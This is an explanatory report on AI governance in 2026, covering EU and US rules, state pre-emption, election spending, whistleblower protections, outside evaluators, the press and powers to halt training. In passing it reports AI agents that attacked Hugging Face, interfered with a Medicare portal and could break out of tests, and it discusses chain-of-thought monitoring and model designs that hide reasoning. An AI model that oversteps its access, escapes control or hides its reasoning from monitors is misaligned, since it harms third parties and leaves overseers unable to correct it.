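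The EU has also postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments moved them to December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay supports the complaint that governments give way when rules threaten competitiveness. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the EU did not postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

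### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption is when federal law overrides state law. If Congress passed a strong national law, pre-emption could simplify the rules without making anyone less safe. If Congress blocked state laws without replacing them, most of the binding safety rules that apply specifically to American developers would no longer exist.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Result |
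|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order by Trump | A Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, and a bar on some broadband funds for states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | A White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No federal law by December |
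| July 2026 | A proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC asked for public comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by a Republican and a Democrat | The Democrat is rewriting it |

This chronology comes from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws without Congress. But a legal threat can influence a state before any court rules on it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. That law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, but a state considering rules on catastrophic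 risk would have noticed what happened to it. In contrast, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the tech industry's trade group had asked him to veto it.

The industry argues for federal pre-emption on the grounds that complying with many different state rules is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. At a debate in December, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that small businesses suffer most from conflicting rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But SB 53 should burden small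 businesses little, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A better argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk is that an engineered virus or an escaped AI agent would not stop at a state border. Even some defenders of state laws accept this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said in the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". In November the National Governors Association took a similar position with support from both parties, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

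The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now proposes "floor pre-emption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, it would override California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. The Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

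### Official investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has proposed to limit state AI laws and has also investigated AI companies. On September 30, the day after the signing of the White House accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

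Australia held a parliamentary hearing after OpenAI's agents interfered with the Medicare portal. Hearings and investigations can make internal documents public, as the Boeing inquiry did, but they are slow, and their findings may come too late if the first disaster is much larger than a hack.

### Money and voters in the 2026 elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether political spending could protect the AI industry from voters. Two networks of political action committees, which raise and spend money on campaigns, focused on AI. The table gives the totals from a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit, published while two of the races entered by Leading the Future, one of the networks, were still undecided.

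| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future had the higher win rate (85% against 59%), but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. A network that supported 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would still win 83% of the time. White (2026) calls supporting likely winners a "back the winners" strategy in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and says it earns goodwill from future legislators and improves the network's record. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

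The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but his defeat is not clear evidence that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it, because the side that favoured regulation spent nearly twice as much and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The attack may even have backfired, since OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

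People and companies in the AI industry funded both sides of the fight over regulation. Leading the Future's largest donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and his company, Anthropic, gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This split gave supporters of regulation a wealthy ally, whereas Olson's theory would lead us to expect a small industry to unite against rules that protect a large public. Madison argued that rivalry between ambitious politicians would protect citizens in a similar way. But a company with products to sell may want rules that suit it, as DuPont did with CFCs, and it can withdraw its money when its interests change.

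In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Data centres raise fears about electricity bills, water and land, and Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People can see these effects where they live, so the polls don't show that voters would give up anything to prevent a catastrophe. A legislator could satisfy many of them by blocking a data centre while doing nothing about the models running elsewhere.

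The effect of the money is hard to separate from a national swing to the Democrats, who won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. In South Carolina, the Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate race despite more than $4 million from Leading the Future, but Republicans also lost where AI groups spent little. Public First's successes are also hard to interpret. For example, Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, unseated a Republican, but so did many other Democrats that year.

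Candidates' behaviour after accepting money is better evidence of what the money bought. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. These politicians may have judged that defying voters was riskier than disappointing donors. But they had no bill to consider when they took these positions, and lobbyists will have two years to persuade them that a particular bill is the wrong one.

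### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but a network that opposes new rules will still need far fewer allies in Congress than one that wants a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with all 56 Democrats in favor, a bill would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members to join them.

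Some Republicans may help. Cruz, who had stopped Warner's bill, later said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican. But Democrats also face their own obstacles. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI because he thinks Congress has made too little progress in three years. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders oppose a similar idea because they want to keep their authority over AI.

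## Employees, journalists and outside evaluators as checks on AI companies

Whatever the new Congress decides, it will need to know what is happening inside AI companies, and official investigations are usually slow. Employees, outside evaluators and journalists may learn of a danger sooner. They can disclose the danger and sometimes embarrass a company into changing course, but they can't order the company to stop.

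### From exit agreements to open letters

In cases of corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees know the most and often have the most to lose. Some AI companies have added to what employees can lose through non-disparagement clauses, which are contract terms that forbid someone to criticize a company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong clause of this kind. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after Vox and other outlets reported on its exit agreements that May.

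The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

In the summer of 2026, staff at several major developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both endorsed pacing. The letter's influence is hard to judge because the Hugging Face attack and a much-publicized resignation at Anthropic came between the letter and the endorsements, and because a chief executive can endorse a slower pace without slowing the company's work.

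Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that pressure from staff can work when there is no time to wait for legislation, because AI companies fear losing the people they need. OpenAI's staff showed how strong this pressure can be in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. But the staff used their power against the body that was supposed to oversee him, and many owned shares whose value depended on the company's success. Their leverage will also shrink if AI takes over more of the research, as Kulveit and colleagues expect for workers in general.

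### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring software can read it for signs that a model is planning something forbidden, and OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two of the company's safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had earlier led a paper that urged developers to keep their models' reasoning open to this kind of monitoring.

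A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that in the summer of 2026 people in the industry were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Balesni proposed inside OpenAI that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal.

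On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and about a week later the company dismissed all three.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
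|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

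OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said that the breach went beyond what they had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak, however, believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

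OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs from competitors. Balesni and Korbak had also used disappearing messages on Signal, which erase evidence that might have supported either side. But OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three leaked information. It also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself a problem, which leaves her dismissal unexplained. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right.

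The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but a cautious employee could easily conclude from the dismissals that speaking up is risky. He wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would protect employees who follow them, but also make it easier for a company to justify dismissing someone who leaks.

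### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Similar terms remained in contracts elsewhere more than two years after OpenAI's dispute over exit agreements ended. On October 21, 2026, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over the company's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a former DeepMind scientist, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Current employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

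Google quickly made partial concessions, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On October 30, an executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On November 3, a spokesperson said new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment. Existing contracts stayed the same, so former employees still depend on a promise Google could withdraw.

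British law already cancels part of the clause. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which can concern a crime or a danger to health and safety. But the law sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or regulator, and a general objection to military contracts might not qualify. Kirsch complained that the clause did not mention an exemption for protected disclosures. An employee who reads only the contract could therefore stay silent about something the law allows her to disclose.

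### Dangers that break no law

American law leaves a larger gap, because most of its protections for private-sector workers apply to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect an employee of a listed AI company who reports securities fraud. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realized before the July attack that the company's agents could break out of a test, and had warned a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected her, since she might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking.

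Federal civil servants have better protection than AI company employees, because they may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report dangers, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who sees the first sign of a problem may not know whether it could cause that much harm. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

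The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025), a bill before the US Senate, would give AI workers roughly the protection that civil servants have. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
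- a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology.

According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker could take a report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. She would need only a reasonable belief that the report was true. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that companies could no longer use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes private.

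Those recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators, so the bill might not have protected the conversations that Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI dismissed them for. The bill also offers no rewards, although rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud in health care. Retaliation may also remain hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies.

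The AI whistleblower bill has not passed despite support from both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

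A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce them again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have no shares to lose and no manager at the company, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from METR would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs), which the company thinks are especially likely to leak.

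This exception protects valuable secrets, but it also covers part of the danger Balesni and Korbak worried about, because a new architecture might hide a model's reasoning. METR could still notice that a model was writing down less of its reasoning, but it might not learn why, or whether Anthropic expected the next model to write down even less.

OpenAI has controlled what evaluators see and part of what they publish. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. It later ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers examined its safety systems from the inside, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Readers of a redacted report can't tell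 whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor or merely embarrassed the company, but a regulator entitled to read the full version could.

No US law requires a developer to give outsiders this kind of access, so unless a contract says otherwise, the company can end it, perhaps just when the evaluators have found something serious. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after it signed the White House accord, which promised outside auditors. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when it published the results of the pilot, and earlier that month it had said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

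Donors provide most of the evaluators' funding. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free computing credits and access to their models. Redwood has relied heavily on grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Donor funding avoids one of the conflicts of interest the Gujarat auditors had, but AI companies still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely checks the evaluators' work.

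The people involved also come from a small group. Greenblatt's proposal circulated inside OpenAI, METR hired him to help read OpenAI's records of the attack, and he has since joined METR. Such expertise is scarce, and an evaluator who knew nobody in the industry would probably find less. But people who have worked together may overlook the same problems, and close contacts make it easier for a company to suspect a leak.

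METR's report on the attack had a large effect for a document with no legal force. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, described it as a shock and resigned within days, warning publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon afterwards. Evaluators can influence a decision this way only if the company lets them publish enough to alarm people.

### What reporters have brought out

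Journalists have less access than evaluators, but companies cannot redact their articles. Several news reports have led AI companies or the US government to make changes within weeks.

| Report | What followed |
|---|---|
| Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI backed down |
| The BBC on Google DeepMind's lifelong clause, October 2026 | Google changed the terms for new employees |
| Politico on a draft AI law that Anthropic was promoting privately, autumn 2026 | Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft |
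| *The New York Times* on Nvidia and chip sales to China, October and November 2026 | The government tightened its export rules, and Congress planned investigations |

Politico's report was useful because Anthropic publicly supports regulation. According to Wiblin, the draft bill would have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that developers might have paid the evaluators who decided whether a model was too dangerous. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected proposals it had been advocating since June. Without the report, though, few people outside Congress could have objected to the details before legislators took them up.

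The Nvidia case attracted far more attention, because a spy story draws more readers than a flaw in an AI company's monitoring. Lau and colleagues report that the *Times* first revealed the chief executive's close relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials believed to be a Chinese asset. Nine days later, it reported that the Commerce Department had approved chip buyers with ties to blacklisted companies. The department then restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

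Reporters also depend on other people to detect the danger. Most of these stories began with an insider, a leaked document or a government official, and an article can make the next insider harder to find. The Information's report on Astra made public that a new model might be harder to monitor, but it also set off the investigation that ended in three dismissals.

### The press's financial ties to AI companies

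News organizations now sell their articles to the companies they report on. In 2024, News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.6% of News Corp's revenue, but the effect on profit is larger because the articles cost little to supply. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, made a deal with OpenAI in 2023. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that year over the use of its articles, and in 2025 it licensed them to Amazon for a reported $20–25 million a year.

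Some news organizations' owners also have financial interests in AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, bought *The Washington Post* in 2013, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The *Post* has reported on DeepMind's contracts, but that is a weak test of its independence because DeepMind's owner, Google, competes with Amazon in cloud computing.

The *Journal* is a better example because it reported the dismissals at OpenAI and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra while its owner was receiving OpenAI's money. This is encouraging, but a few published stories cannot show whether an editor softened or dropped others. Beattie and colleagues knew which car recalls a newspaper had left out, but nobody has a similar list of what AI companies have done.

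Besley and Prat's model suggests that these ties do the least harm when outlets depend on different companies. Politico has little financial reason to protect Anthropic, and the *Times* is suing OpenAI. This safeguard would weaken if most outlets came to rely on licensing income from across the industry, because they would then share a reason to oppose rules that might reduce that income.

Donors pay for some of the specialist reporting that the market undersupplies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. Such funding can keep a reporter on a technical subject for months. But Open Philanthropy has also financed much of the AI safety field, so reporters who rely on its grants may be slower to question the field's assumptions or investigate its organizations.

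Journalists' reliance on company sources may affect more stories than money does. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied how six British news outlets covered AI and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that a third of the sources came from industry. The study predates ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026, so coverage may have become more critical since. But a reporter who wants to know what a model did in a test usually still has to ask the company that ran it.

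### Whether people believe the news

A warning in the press protects people only if someone who can act on it believes it. In September 2025, 28% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, fairly and accurately. This was the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in the 1970s. About half of Democrats had that much trust, compared with 8% of Republicans. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time.

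Reporting can still be useful when trust in the media is low. Google changed its contracts because its employees objected, and those employees could check the BBC's story against the contracts they had signed. Investors and regulators can also act on an accurate report that most of the public ignores or disbelieves. Distrust is a greater obstacle when the remedy is a new law, because most bills will need support from Republican senators, whose voters are among the least likely to believe newspapers and broadcasters.

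## Who could order an AI developer to stop

Suppose warnings have failed, and a developer's managers have decided to continue training a model that some of their own staff think could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who might overrule them would have to know about the danger, have the power to intervene, and act in time. It also matters whose interests they serve, since someone who can stop a company can misuse that power.

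### The company's board

A company's directors can meet within hours, ask for any document and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, ahead of investors' profits. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

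The board had not accused Altman of training a dangerous model, and it explained itself so poorly that outsiders had little reason to take its side. Directors who could show an alarming test result might have held out longer, but they might never see such a result. Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, later said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. A restructuring in October 2025 left it with only about a quarter of the shares in the business, OpenAI Group, but it appoints the directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. In the example, the danger arises during training, so that power might come too late and the Foundation might have to act through the company's board. Nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards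 when the restructuring took effect.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than investors to want training to continue. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI director who sits on the Foundation's board, has said something close to what the staff in the example believe. WUFT's *Florida attorney general seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He said in September 2026 that he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on October 1. A director who wants to order a stop needs the support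 of a majority of the board.

Even a majority may give way to outside pressure, as Nvidia's board did when President Trump lobbied it to reinstate Jensen Huang. Lau and colleagues report that the board had said less than a week earlier that it did not intend to bring him back.

### What American law allows

No federal agency has a power designed to stop a dangerous training run. The executive order behind the government's voluntary reviews of new models expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that two Commerce Department bodies receive warnings, but says neither has the authority to make companies report AI incidents. In the example, the government would probably hear of the danger only if the developer or one of its employees reported it voluntarily.

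The government can still improvise. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration imposed export controls in June that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was, and a legal technology firm sued. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the controls lasted from June 12 to June 30. The Commerce Department then rescinded them but reserved the right to reconsider.

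This is the clearest case so far of a government taking an AI company's models out of use. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they may do little to stop a company that trains a model in its own country and doesn't share it.

State attorneys general have tried to use older laws. On August 4, a group of them wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, saying the company's failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". They demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). The demand would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does, but only a court could turn it into an order.

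On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The Tom's Hardware article *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the consumer protection law he cited provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", so a Florida order might not reach training elsewhere.

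California has a better chance, because OpenAI is based there. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, four months after the attack, claiming that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, even an official with subpoena power may not learn what he needs in time.

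Judges may also doubt that the decision is theirs. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed that it had adequate safety measures. The company replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but Congress has not yet settled that question.

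### The European Union's control of its market

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw the model.

A company that wants European customers has a strong reason to comply, but it could give up those customers and continue training in California. Mehta notes that some of the EU's duties apply while a model is in development, but that they largely don't cover tools a company builds purely for its own use. The developer in the example might avoid the rules by using its new model only for research. European officials have less to gain than American ones from protecting an American company, but closing the EU market would not keep out an AI system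 that had escaped.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft federal law that Anthropic was promoting privately until Politico reported on it would create a power to halt AI models. Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026, that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The main terms come from Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and from Wiblin, who opposes the draft. A halt would work roughly as follows:

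1. An outside evaluator, whom the developer may pay, finds an imminent risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
2. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case. It must explain how and when the model could cause the harm, and why no milder measure would prevent it.
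3. A judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, decides the case without deferring to the secretary's judgement.
4. The order lapses after 45 days unless the government proves its whole case again.

The power would cover training and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to the developer in the example. But if making the model safe took six months, the government would have to win in court four times. No other federal agency could order a halt on its own.

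The requirement that a risk be imminent may be a greater obstacle than the required number of victims. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly qualify, even though the expected death toll would be about 800 million. California's SB 53, from which Anthropic took its figures, requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" but not imminent (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). A threshold meant for company planning may be too high for deciding when a government can step in.

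The FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary act first. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the secretary could suspend training, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, according to PolicyRisk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody. The secretary would therefore be more likely to hear of trouble early.

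A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power as applying to deployed models that cause catastrophic harm, so the power might not apply to a model still in training.

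Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also pointed out that the draft would require companies to report models that break out and gain access to outside systems.

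Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, while a mistake with advanced AI could be permanent. He added that under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has received notice. He wants the government to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. His argument is strongest where training could become dangerous within days. If the danger is months away, a court hearing adds little risk and gives the developer a chance to correct a mistaken accusation.

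### Whether states should be able to act too

The draft would have overridden state rules on matters such as incident reporting. Wiblin noticed that it also had a clause listing the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including by court order. Nothing in the leaked text connected this clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power as written, but he suspects that the drafters meant to take it away. Losing this power would matter for lawsuits already under way. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mostly over harm to young users, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Mowshowitz reports that they also asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

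Cimino replied that Congress should pre-empt state safety laws only in exchange for a strong national standard, and that some members won't vote for a bill without pre-emption. He promised to rewrite the draft to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut models down. Wiblin objected that this still wouldn't let a state order a halt. Even if everyone in California's government believed an unreleased model might kill everyone in the state, they could only hope that the Commerce Secretary would go to court.

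The president can fire the secretary, whose department promotes American AI, much as the ministry above Japan's nuclear regulator promoted nuclear power. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same Washington court, so that they could act if the secretary refused to. Most attorneys general are elected, and some might sue for publicity, but a judge would still have to accept their evidence. The proposal keeps one national standard, so it avoids the conflicting rules that the industry complains about. It would help only if the states could see the evaluators' findings. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

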